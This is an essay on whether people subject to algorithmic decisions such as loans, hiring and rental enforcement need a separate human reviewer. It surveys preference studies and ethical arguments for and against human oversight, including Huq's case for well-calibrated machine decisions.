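In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 conference poster, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues asked 295 participants to imagine applying for a bank loan and to choose between two kinds of human oversight. One took place before the decision reached the applicant, and the other only if the applicant appealed. Participants preferred the earlier oversight, which the researchers attributed to an aversion to algorithms.

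The preference is puzzling if applicants care only about getting the loan. Suppose the bank's algorithm would approve 60 of every 100 applicants, and a human checker would reverse one in ten of its approvals and one in ten of its refusals. If the checker sees every case beforehand, six approvals become refusals and four refusals become approvals, which leaves 58 people with a loan. If the checker sees only appeals, nobody loses an approval. 64 people would get a loan if all 40 refused applicants appealed, and 61 would if only ten did.

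Xia and colleagues suspected that people had not noticed this asymmetry. In a second study, with 974 participants, half read a description of what oversight does, including that a revision could help the applicant but could also hurt them, especially if the first decision was already favourable. All participants then rated their preference from 1 (absolutely prefer oversight before the decision) to 7 (absolutely prefer it on appeal). The researchers report that the description moved people towards oversight on appeal. The size of this shift depended on whether a human or an algorithm had made the initial decision (p < 0.001), though this interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers.

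A preference that shifts after a sentence or two of explanation is not very settled, and this explanation was one-sided. It included the risk that a human check might lead to an applicant losing an approval, but left out the effort of appealing, the wait, and the chance that a reviewer will be reluctant to overturn a refusal the bank has already sent. Describing those drawbacks might have moved people back.

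Participants also had to choose one stage or the other, so the studies show which human people would keep if they had to give one up. They don't show whether either human makes the other unnecessary. In the version where a human made the initial decision, both options added a second human, and participants chose only the stage at which to add that person.

### Why people prefer a person to an algorithm as reviewer

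Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, noted that decision subjects generally prefer human reviewers to algorithmic ones. They proposed that people want control over the process because it improves their chance of a favourable outcome, and that a human seems easier to influence than a machine. In an online study, they found that people who wanted more control over their lives also preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the result and made sure the reviewer understood them.

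This resembles Thibaut and Walker's theory, in which people let somebody else decide as long as they control how their case is presented. However, the link to desire for control is a correlation, so some other trait could cause both. For example, people who distrust large organisations might want more control over their lives and also want a human to hear their appeal.

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, found something similar in five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Groups discussed imaginary organisations that were considering automating stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring or police work. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and bad at anything that required judgement about a whole person. They credited humans with compassion and a willingness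 to bend the rules.

The researchers call this last quality negotiability. A person who contests a decision usually argues that the data were wrong or that the decision maker misapplied the criteria, whereas a person who negotiates may accept both and ask the decision maker to go beyond them. One participant imagined telling an employer that they met only some of the requirements but would learn fast, and offering to work for a month on trial. Another, who worked in social housing, was happy for a chatbot to explain how to pay the rent, but thought a tenant who couldn't pay it would always need a human.

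Participants even saw an advantage in human inconsistency. Two Americans discussed calling a credit card company and getting different answers at eleven o'clock and at one. "It depends on who you get on the phone," one said. If every bank used the same algorithm, a customer refused by one bank would gain nothing by trying another. A German participant made the same point about jobs, saying that if employers shared one system, a thousand applications would all be rejected in the same way.

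These are reasons to want a reviewer who might say yes, which is not quite the same as wanting one who decides the case correctly. If Kim can talk a loan officer into an exception, an applicant with the same finances but less confidence on the phone may not get one. One participant spoke fondly of the Old West bank manager who lent to people because he knew their families, but he presumably gave worse terms to families he did not know. Woodruff and colleagues accept that institutions automate partly to get rid of this favouritism, and they leave open how a system could let people negotiate without it.

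Some workshop participants also wanted to be treated with respect, which had little to do with getting the outcome they wanted. A Finnish participant wanted someone who would explain a decision with empathy instead of a machine that says "You're bad." Others thought that leaving humans out of a decision devalued the person it affected.

Researchers can try to separate the wish to correct mistakes from these other motives by varying how many mistakes a system makes. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued re-review almost exactly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2, and the researchers had decided beforehand to treat any change within 5 points as negligible. If job seekers wanted re-review mainly to reverse wrongful rejections, they should have valued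 it more at the higher error rate.

They take this as a sign that people value procedure partly for its own sake, and cite experiments by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), who found that a chance to speak makes a procedure seem fairer even when it comes too late to change the decision. But the wish for influence described by Lyons and colleagues would produce the same flat line. An applicant who hopes to win the reviewer over wants that chance after any rejection, deserved or not, and in a crowded field most rejections have nothing to do with the system's error rate. Job seekers might also have trusted the appeal less at a company whose system made so many mistakes. The result is evidence against a wish for error correction alone, but it doesn't show whether people want influence or respect.

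Neither motive gives people much reason to value an employee who checks Kim's file without hearing from Kim. This may be why having a human in the original decision made human review only slightly less appealing.

The preference for a human reviewer also has limits. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) studied how people judge different reviews of an algorithm's decision. According to Wang and colleagues, one of its findings was that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of review than to who carried it out. A bank that replaces a quick automated review with a slow human one may therefore disappoint even customers who say they prefer humans.

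### What people ask for when a human has already taken part

Most of this research concerns decisions made by an algorithm, so a reviewer would be the first human to see the case. People who want a human to review an algorithm's decision may not want a second person to review the first person's work. Their answers are direct evidence of whether they want that second person only if they knew that a human had already taken part.

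Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain, for *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. The interviews used the same planned Amsterdam system as the civil servant experiment. Each host read a news item about a city that used AI to support its housing inspectors, and then a letter addressed to them personally. The letter said the city had found that their home was an illegal holiday rental and might demand a penalty of up to €21,750. They could object by telephone within six weeks.

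Finally, the hosts saw an information sheet that set out the procedure. A neighbour or rental platform reports an address, and the system calculates the probability of fraud. After preliminary research and a field investigation, a supervisor decides whether the rental is illegal. A human had done far more here than the employee at Kim's bank, but the hosts still generally wanted a human to review the decision. They thought an AI reviewer could not change the result, whereas a person could deal with grey areas and questions beyond a standard list.

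Some hosts may have formed their wish for a human reviewer while picturing a much smaller human role than the sheet described. The interviewers asked about ways to object when they showed the letter, before the hosts had read the sheet about the supervisor's investigation. The news item had already said that employees investigate reports with the system's help, so no host should have thought the city's process was fully automated.

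Even the sheet showed the hosts little of the supervisor's work. It listed factors that had raised the fraud score, such as the street and whether the report was anonymous, each with a number beside it, but nothing a supervisor had seen at the property. One host asked whether the city was saying that they had rented illegally or only that there was a probability of it. An inspector who had visited the home should have been able to answer that. If the city had described the inspector's findings, the hosts might have felt less need for a second person, or they might have wanted one to check the inspector, but the interviews can't show which.

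Hosts wanted a reviewer who would listen and cooperate, not just any human. One contrasted this with a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue." Many thought the reviewer should also be an expert in AI. Many also wanted a third party, because the city had more power and knew more about its own system than they did. One asked for somebody "equally informed but who did not build the system." A second employee in the same office would only partly meet this request for independence.

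The hosts thought the city should check its own work even if people could ask for a review. They agreed that people who had been wrongly accused should not have to correct the AI's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One said the AI should be "contested by the employees before they send you the letter." Another proposed that the city contact the owner before issuing any warning, explain why the system had flagged the address, and talk it through. If the flag was wrong, the reviewer would stop the system from flagging that person again.

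Yurrita and colleagues report that most hosts did not object to an algorithm in the original decision but insisted on a human at review. These attitudes are consistent if the hosts distinguish between suspecting someone and accusing them. The algorithm may pick out an address, but some hosts wanted a person to confirm the suspicion before the city acted on it, and most wanted a person to talk to afterwards.

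The interviews show the range of reasons people give, but the sample was too small and unusual to show how common each reason is. All 21 hosts had at least a bachelor's degree. A few said they would not have read the information sheet if the interviewer hadn't asked them to.

In 2019 the Australian government asked for public comments on draft ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. *Conceptualising Contestability* analyses the 65 published submissions that mentioned contesting decisions or related ideas such as appeal and compensation. Several explicitly asked for human review. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wrote that the right to it should apply whenever AI has assisted a decision, "even if the final decision is made by a human," so in their view human involvement does not replace human review.

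In another submission, Anand Tamboli, writing for a technology company, claimed a right to "a final determination made by a person", which a human at either stage could satisfy. If a loan officer decided Kim's application, the bank would already have met this demand and would owe Kim no further review. The University of Queensland's Centre for Policy Futures thought it mattered little whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, and that the basis of the decision and the possibility of appeal were more important.

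Most of the submissions came from businesses and academics, so they are poor evidence of what the people affected by automated decisions want. They do show that organisations likely to run such reviews imagine them much as they imagine reviews of human decisions. The researchers wonder whether this amounts to "humanity-fetishism", a belief that human decision makers are special in some way. They also suggest that people may simply like human review because they are used to it, since every reviewer was human until recently.

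If unfamiliarity with AI were the main reason people prefer humans, those whom AI had already evaluated should care less about having one. The conjoint experiment allows a rough test, since three-quarters of its job seekers said that an AI system had evaluated them before. A human in the original decision was worth 26.9 points to this group and 28.2 to everyone else, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.36). This gives no sign that the preference for humans fades as people get used to automated evaluation, but the test covers only the original decision, and people whom AI has evaluated as job applicants have not necessarily dealt with an AI reviewer.

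### Decisions people would leave to an algorithm

In workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues, participants often thought that simple decisions needed neither an explanation nor a human review. An American said that a driver caught on camera running a red light should just get the ticket. A German saw no need for a human judge over a parking fine, assuming the photograph was completely accurate. This view depends largely on that assumption. If a driver disputes the photograph, perhaps because someone has copied the number plate, the case is no longer simple.

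Accuracy also sometimes mattered more than explanation when the stakes were very high. Participants discussing stroke diagnosis often preferred the more accurate system to the one that provided explanations, and one Finn remarked that a good explanation is little comfort to someone already in a casket. A later appeal would be useless to a patient who had died, too. A few participants in other discussions worried instead that a system could be too accurate, because nobody would believe a person who said that a highly trusted system had made a mistake.

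What people would accept from a machine sometimes depended on what happened afterwards. One American, discussing credit scores, would accept the most accurate system without an explanation, as long as they could still appeal and discuss the score with someone. This person made human review on appeal a condition for accepting the algorithm, but didn't ask for human involvement before that.

The job seekers were similarly willing to accept more errors to get a human-led system. The weights from the conjoint experiment imply that, all else equal, people would split almost evenly between an AI that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and a human-led system that wrongly rejects 30%. In their actual choices, 77% picked systems with a human more often than systems without one. The other 23% may not all prefer machines, because eight choices per person, with five other features changing at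 the same time, give only a rough idea of any individual's preference.

Large surveys find more resistance than this, but they tend to ask about AI in general. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and about two in three said they wouldn't want to apply for a job if AI helped the employer decide. They also cite Bansak and Paulson (2024), whose conjoint experiment varied how well human and algorithmic decision makers performed. People often preferred the human, but the preference could depend on performance and on the kind of decision. Unlike the job seekers, who were choosing a system to judge themselves, these participants judged decisions about other people.

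Some people disapprove of AI in hiring but are still willing to apply to employers that use it. On a five-point scale, the job seekers averaged 2.85 when asked whether employers had the right to use AI in hiring, slightly below the midpoint, and 3.24 for willingness to apply to such employers. About 8% doubted that the practice was legitimate but still intended to apply. Some applicants simply need a job, so an employer that counts applications may wrongly conclude that nobody minds the lack of human involvement.

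## The ethical reasons for a separate human check

Most participants in these studies wanted a human reviewer, and many wanted one even when a human had helped make the original decision. A bank that ignores this preference will have unhappy customers. Whether it also wrongs them is an ethical question, and we can answer it with surveys only if people's expectations matter morally in themselves.

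### Whether the expectation is itself a reason

When Kim expects a human reviewer, Kim may be predicting that the bank will provide one or thinking that it should. The prediction matters morally mainly when the bank caused it. For example, if the bank's website promises that staff will look again at every refusal, and Kim applies there for that reason, an automated review breaks that promise. The belief that the bank should provide a human reviewer is harder to assess, because people can be wrong about what others owe them.

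One defence of that belief is based on legitimacy. If an organisation may exercise power over people only through procedures they can accept, then widespread rejection of appeals decided only by machines is a defect in those appeals. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan holds a demanding version of this view, in which the law's claim to citizens' allegiance depends on their taking part as morally responsible equals. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), which argues against such a right, answers that a state can be legitimate without involving each person in its deliberations. But Huq offers no full theory of legitimacy and admits that this leaves the answer incomplete.

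The psychologist Tom Tyler's research suggests a more practical link between acceptance and legitimacy. People who feel an official has heard them are more willing to obey the law afterwards, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence. This gives governments a much stronger reason to listen than it gives a bank, which asks nothing further of an applicant it has refused.

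Shany (2023) examined how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights, and applied the results to a possible right to a human decision. The justifications relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Public support has therefore counted in practice, but these criteria mostly describe how people have argued for rights, so they can't show that it should count.

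Another defence is that people's judgements are evidence about ethics. Many moral philosophers, following John Rawls, test a theory against considered judgements, which people reach calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. If nearly everyone who thought carefully about machine-only appeals found them wrong, defenders of a theory that approved of them would need to explain why. Huq accepts that a widely shared moral intuition may be relevant evidence but denies that it settles the matter.

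The existing studies contain few judgements of this quality. A short description shifted the preferences that Xia and colleagues recorded, the job seekers had a personal stake, and participants in the loan experiment read only a brief story. The Amsterdam hosts had more time to think, but there were only 21 of them.

People may also want a human reviewer because they hope to sway one, as suggested by the link Lyons and colleagues found with desire for control. That hope can be legitimate. Kim may want to explain that six months of low income followed an illness, and a fair hearing exists to allow such explanations. But if Kim is counting on charm, the preference for a human gives the bank no moral reason to provide one.

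A more damaging objection is that a powerless reviewer could satisfy the expectation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in rulings on unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and a human referee would then review the recommendation. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Agreeing would clearly be easier for the referee, who would then just sign. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

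A claimant who saw only the signature might be content. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) warned that some ways of explaining a decision could inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases, and a human name at the bottom of a letter could do the same. The subtitle of In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises a similar worry, that oversight may be a way to induce unwarranted trust. Hardly anyone who wants human review would accept a reviewer who confirmed every refusal, even if nobody found out. They must therefore want review to achieve something beyond meeting the expectation that it happens.

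Following public preferences can also do harm. In 2018, according to Huq, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. It went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. The residents who wanted humans in charge presumably also wanted the defective pipes removed.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time call for AI to make decisions instead of humans. If legitimacy depends on acceptance, the case for human review would then disappear. But if people's judgements are only evidence, someone would still have to ask whether the public had learned something or had merely got used to having no choice. Public expectations are a good reason to look for an ethical argument, but they are a poor substitute for one.

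### Correcting error

The simplest argument for a separate check is that every system makes mistakes, and the person concerned often knows something that would reveal them. Huq cites an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance. Nobody discovered the error until "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

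Huq objects that the example shows one success and leaves out the failures. Reviewers also make mistakes, and people with bad cases appeal too. Huq calls these people "Elizabeth Taylors" and expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than merit. The reviewer then faces a mixture of true and false stories with no easy way to tell them apart.

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of those 100 appeal, and so do 200 of the 900 who were refused correctly. A reviewer who recognises 80% of the wrongful refusals but also reverses 20% of the correct ones corrects 40 mistakes and makes 40 new ones. The bank has paid for 250 reviews and still has 100 mistakes. Some of the new mistakes may be serious. Huq points out that reversing a correct decision to hold someone before trial can lead to a violent crime, and that a welfare payment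 to someone ineligible may come at a needier person's expense.

A bank could limit appeals to applicants who only just missed the cut-off, since a new fact is most likely to matter in their cases. Huq finds the same weakness in this design, because undeserving applicants near the cut-off can appeal too. This objection applies to any appeal, including one that a machine decides.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of mistake. If the bank left a zero off Kim's income, a payslip will prove the error, and an applicant whose income was recorded correctly has no payslip that shows otherwise. Reviewers are more likely to make mistakes in borderline cases that depend on judgement. One could also reply that wrongly refusing someone a home is worse than wrongly granting a loan, so replacing 40 wrongful refusals with 40 wrongly granted loans is an improvement. That reply has to be defended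 case by case, and the whole argument needs evidence of how accurate reviewers are.

Kim needs a chance to supply the correction, normally after learning what the bank relied on, and a decision-maker that will not simply repeat the mistake. Neither requires a human. An independent algorithm that could read the payslip would be enough, and would be preferable if it were more accurate. An employee involved in the original decision may catch an error that is visible in the file, but can't catch one that only Kim knows about.

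### Being heard after learning the reasons

Some writers think that a chance to contest a decision matters even when it corrects no error. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which concerns AI that assists courts, identifies two such views in theories of procedural justice. One holds that letting people contest a decision respects them as rational, autonomous agents, and the other that it respects them as beings who live in relationships with others. On both views, deciding about someone without letting them reply treats them as an object to sort.

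Kim can't reply to reasons that the bank has not given, so the reasons have to come first. Lyons and colleagues write that under Australian administrative law, people who have standing to appeal a decision can request a statement of the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. They also describe a case in Houston, where the school district used an algorithm to evaluate teachers and in some cases to end their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they had no meaningful way to challenge this, because the company behind the system would not release its methods.

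An employee who silently reads Kim's file therefore can't provide the hearing, so on this argument the usual kind of human involvement does not replace review. But the hearing can come before the decision, as long as Kim already has the reasons. The bank could warn Kim that a refusal is likely, explain why, and hear Kim's response as part of making the original decision.

Huq doubts that the law values personal participation as highly as this argument assumes. Legislatures change people's rights without hearing from each of them. Criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers, and those who represent themselves must follow procedures they may barely understand. A hearing may also have nothing to consider if a rule fixes in advance which facts count. For example, a driver who exceeded a 50-mile-per-hour limit gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty.

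These examples prove less than they seem to. A law applies to everyone, whereas the refusal singles out Kim, and voters can remove the people who passed the law. A lawyer speaks for the client, so the client still gets a hearing. The driver can dispute the speed camera's reading even if the rule allows no excuses.

Huq's other objection, that software can often explain a model's result better than a person can, is harder to answer. If Kim needs an explanation, a machine may be the better source. That leaves the wish to talk to a human, which Huq compares to an aesthetic preference and thinks our children may not share.

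If respect means treating Kim as a rational agent, Huq may be right. A system meets the requirements of this kind of hearing if it takes in Kim's reasons, checks them and changes the result when they are good. When Huq wrote, a typical scoring model could not process a letter about an illness. Language models now can, but a bank would still have to let the model change the refusal.

The relational view gives more support to having a human listener. If a hearing is partly a way for members of a community to recognise one another, software can't take a member's place. Yurrita Semperena concludes from the Amsterdam interviews that people's capacity to contest a decision depends on their dealings with officials and third parties as well as on individual self-determination. Marco Almada, quoted by Lyons and colleagues, holds that users and third parties must at a bare minimum be able to "effectively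 seek human intervention" in an automated decision. Almada also proposes review by a third party's algorithm, so the human need not be the only reviewer.

### Not judging one's own decision

Lyons and colleagues draw on Leventhal for a point about how fair appeals to the same decision maker seem. The ethical argument for a separate reviewer would hold even if applicants never learned who had reviewed their cases. An employee who reviews their own decision has an interest in having been right, and even an honest one tends to read the same file the same way twice.

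Laux (2023) generalises the idea in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. People who oversee AI may lack competence or have harmful incentives, so institutions should build distrust of them into the design of their roles. The public can then trust the system because of its checks, rather than hoping that the overseer is good at the job. For Kim's bank, this means not relying on the good faith of either the first employee or the reviewer.

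A reviewer needs to have no self-interest in the original decision and to make errors that are independent of the first decider's. The model that refused Kim might be more impartial than any employee, since it has no pride to protect and so no reluctance to admit a mistake. But its errors would not be independent, because rescoring the same data would repeat the original mistake.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants, and all of them appeal to a second model with the same error rate. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 1% of creditworthy applicants are refused twice, compared with 10% if the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. The figure will probably fall between the two if both models were trained on the same lending records, or if the appeal goes instead to a human reviewer who sees the first score and relies on it.

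This argument therefore requires a different decider, human or not. If an employee refused Kim, an outside algorithm might be more independent than a colleague at the next desk. The argument is only about who should not hear an appeal, so another argument is needed to establish that the bank owes Kim one.

### Having someone answerable

Human decision makers are often wrong or biased, but as Binns and colleagues note, we can at least hold them accountable and demand that they justify their decisions. The argument from answerability builds on this: someone harmed by a decision should be able to find a person who can say why it was right, and who will bear some of the blame if it was not. A model may produce an explanation, but nobody can reprimand it, and an apology from it would involve no sacrifice.

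Huq replies that people already shape the machine's decisions. Designers chose its goal, its training data and the facts it considers, so people did supply the reasons for a refusal, but earlier and in general form. Because these reasons are fixed in code, officials may also find it harder to adjust them afterwards than a court would to adjust its own. If Kim objects to any use of credit scores, the executive who approved the model is a better person to ask than a loan officer.

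But that executive can answer only for the policy. If Kim says the policy made no sense in this case, the executive cannot judge that objection, having never seen the case. Someone who has studied the case can defend the refusal or withdraw it.

Involving a person in an automated decision can also blur who is responsible for it. Under the Nevada plan, the referee would have a few minutes to check a ruling drafted by software before signing it. If the ruling was wrong, the department could blame the referee, and the referee could blame the software. A person who signs a decision is meaningfully answerable for it only if they had the time and authority to decide otherwise.

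A person with real authority raises the opposite problem. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) considers employment services in which an algorithm recommends support for job seekers and a caseworker makes the final decision. Policymakers choose the algorithm to serve public goals, such as lower unemployment. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, policymakers lose control over whether the service meets those goals. In an experiment on a standard dataset, the overseer's changes had a significant effect even when only a limited number were allowed. Caseworkers who can overrule the algorithm to help one job seeker can therefore also undo a policy for which others answer to the public, so they need supervision too.

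Answerability requires a human, but that person need not be new to the case or come in after the decision. It can come from an employee who really decided Kim's application and will explain the decision if Kim asks, or from a reviewer who confirms or reverses a model's refusal and takes responsibility for the result. The first substitution claim is strongest on this argument, since one human at either point is enough.

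### Attention to the individual case

Many arguments for human judgement appeal to the idea that a decision maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A statistical model cannot assess Kim this way, because it bases its refusal on what happened to other borrowers with similar figures, and more data will only give it more borrowers to generalise from.

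Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that the use of predictive algorithms in court can't be reconciled with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because the algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations. The law has traditionally drawn its credibility from careful evaluation of the person before it.

Huq finds the contrast too sharp. Programmers can give an algorithm any information about Kim that is reasonably available, and a loan officer who thinks "people with gaps in their income often default" is also generalising. Governments rely on population-wide evidence when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and few people think that insults individuals.

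Huq thinks individual evidence does matter in one setting, which can be explained with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have changed if the screen had been another colour.

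The difference matters when a decision is a punishment for past conduct. If a city fines homeowners based on their street and the type of report it received, an owner who obeys the rules runs the same risk of a fine as a similar owner who breaks them, so the fine deters nobody. Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that most official uses of machine learning make predictions instead of finding facts about the past. The decision on Kim's loan rests on a prediction, but the Amsterdam letter accused hosts of having rented illegally, so they had good reason to ask what the city had found at their homes. Booking records could supply that evidence without human judgement.

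The best reply to Huq is that having evidence about an individual is different from judging whether a rule fits that individual. A bank could feed Kim's medical history into a model and still have no one ask whether a rule about gaps in income should apply to someone who has been ill. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue along these lines that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual case for replacing flawed humans with machines leaves out. A sceptic could reply that an experienced loan officer answers such questions by remembering other customers. If so, individual justice in Binns's strict sense may be rare among humans as well.

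If the argument is right, a human must actually decide the case, with access to whatever makes it unusual. That human could be at either stage, though review has an advantage because Kim's objection brings out the unusual facts. The choice of stage depends on whether the bank owes applicants individual attention or only the chance to ask for it. If it owes them the attention itself, it also owes it to those who never appeal, and only a human in the original decision can give it to them.

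### Dignity and trading places

Appeals to dignity are common in this debate and often vague. Huq cites a survey of United States Supreme Court opinions that found five meanings of the word. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) makes a more exact argument, that in a democracy those who judge should also be open to judgement. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that they could one day be a defendant themselves. This gives the juror a reason for humility and makes the verdict a form of self-rule, in which citizens govern one another instead of submitting to an outside power.

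A machine can't stand in the defendant's place, since it has no liberty to lose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joke that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. They argue for preserving human judgement in certain areas even if machines come to produce better results by every measure.

A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), connects the idea to mercy. It argues that judges who can imagine themselves as defendants are more able to show mercy, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

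One objection is that trading places matters only as a means to fair and restrained judgement. Human judges may be tempted to impose on others what they would never accept for themselves, and being subject to the same judgement restrains them. A machine with no interests has no such temptation, so citizens might get such judgement from it in another way. The reply is that self-rule is more than good treatment. A benevolent foreign governor might treat people well, but those people would still not be governing themselves.

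Huq disputes the assumption that humans treat people with more dignity than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may sum someone up in minutes, expose their failings to a stranger and dislike them for bad reasons, none of which a machine does. Some users of an online therapy program found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who face a good deal of stigma, might feel the same relief. Mercy is also a weak basis for a right to a human decision, because by definition nobody has a right to mercy.

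It is true that Kim has no right to mercy, but a bank that removes every person who could show it makes mercy impossible, and a customer might fairly object to that. The point about humiliation is a good reason to let people choose a machine, but it doesn't justify withholding a person from those who want one.

It is unclear how far the role-reversal argument extends beyond criminal trials. A loan officer can be refused a loan, so the roles are reversible in principle, but a bank's customers are not governing themselves when the bank refuses a loan. Where the argument applies, it requires a human to make the decisive judgement. The jury does this in the original decision. A fresh human review could also do it, but a deferential review would leave the machine's judgement in place. Mercy fits more naturally at the review stage, because someone has to know what the rule would impose before deciding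 to relax it.

### Huq's alternative

Huq's objections to the separate arguments are part of a larger case against a general right to human involvement. People design every machine-learning system, so a right to some human contribution would change nothing. To mean anything, the right must require human judgement after the machine has produced a result about a particular person. That includes both a check by an employee before the bank sends the result and a review after Kim objects, so Huq's case applies to both.

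The central claim is that the bank should improve its data or model instead of reviewing cases one by one. If Kim wins an appeal because the model ignored a fact that matters, the model ignored the same fact for everyone else, including those who did not appeal. Individual review uses money that could pay for testing, and it may keep a bad system in use longer by making its failures tolerable. Adding human discretion can also create new injustices. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

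Huq also argues that a mistake does not by itself show that anyone has wronged Catherine Taylor. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that they will convict some innocent people. For Huq, the proper question is whether the system that judged Taylor was good. Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The system making the decision would need sound training data and would have to meet common standards of performance.

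In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the right has failed on every ground from accuracy to dignity. Adam-Prassl proposes that the law foster human agency in ways that go beyond putting a person in the process.

Huq's argument is strongest against the view that adding a human necessarily reduces errors. It is a weaker reason to deny Kim any individual remedy. Courts accept that some convictions are mistaken without knowing which ones, but they also hear appeals from people who can point to the mistake. Similarly, a bank that knows its model is right 95% of the time can't use that accuracy to justify upholding a decision that a customer's payslip proves wrong.

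Individual appeals and system-wide repair can also support each other. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* observes that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error, and Huq allows that reviews might help with diagnosis. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide rules that dominate American proposals. However, Lyons and colleagues warn that appeals may not reveal biases embedded in an algorithm, for which audits may be better suited.

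Huq also limits the argument to high-volume decisions by the state for which plenty of past data exist, and excludes decisions with an ethical component. These limits matter for Kim. Deciding whether a bank should make an exception for someone who has been ill seems to have an ethical component.

### Where each argument places the human

No single argument shows that humans are needed for both the decision and the review, but two arguments together can. Suppose that a person should hear Kim's case and that nobody should review their own decision. If an employee refused Kim without a hearing, the bank needs a second employee to hear Kim and review the refusal. If the first employee listened to Kim before deciding, an independent algorithm could conduct the review, because a person has already heard Kim.

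In the table, "either" means that one human is enough, wherever the bank places them.

| Argument | What it requires | Where it supports a human | Would an independent algorithm do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting error | New information and a decider that won't repeat the mistake | Neither, unless humans prove more accurate | Yes |
| Being heard, as a rational agent | A decider who responds to Kim's reply to the reasons | Neither | Yes, if it can weigh the reply and change the result |
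| Being heard, as a member of a community | A human listener, once Kim knows the reasons | Review, or the original decision if the bank consults Kim first | No |
| Not judging one's own decision | A different decider, if there is a review | Neither | Yes |
| Having someone answerable | A human with time and authority | Either | No |
| Individual attention, if the bank owes it to everyone | Human judgement of every case | Original decision | No |
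| Individual attention, if the chance to ask for it is enough | Human judgement on request | Either | No |
| Trading places | A human who makes the judgement that counts | Either, but review must be fresh | No |
| Mercy | A human who can relax the rule | Either, but more naturally review | No |
| A human listener and a different decider, after an employee has refused Kim without a hearing | A second human | Both | No |

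## The case for involving humans only on appeal

Several of the ethical arguments call for one human without settling where in the process that person should be involved. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for review in *How AI can learn from the law*. They assume that most healthcare organisations want a human somewhere in their automated decisions, and argue that this person does the most good when involved only on appeal.

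Most of their examples are medical. They think appeals are especially useful when patients compete for scarce resources such as organs, ventilators or hospital beds. But they intend the proposal to cover lending and other fields too. If they are right, Kim's bank could stop having an employee decide doubtful cases, as long as a person hears Kim's appeal.

### Six reasons to wait for an appeal

Cost is the simplest reason. If the bank refuses 10,000 applicants and 1,100 of them appeal, its staff read 1,100 files instead of 10,000. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes a similar argument about courts. A society that wants fewer wrong verdicts can spend more on every trial or let the losing side appeal. Litigants often know when a court has got their case wrong, so letting them choose which cases to appeal helps the higher court focus on the cases with mistakes.

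Appeals can also show an organisation what its model is missing. If many applicants mention an illness when they object, the bank has found a variable to add, one that its employees would not have seen in the files. An appeal also leaves a record of the complaint and its result, while changes that employees make before a decision is issued may go unrecorded. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) describes how assessors in Cook County, Illinois, used to adjust a model's house valuations case by case without keeping proper statistics on how often or by how much.

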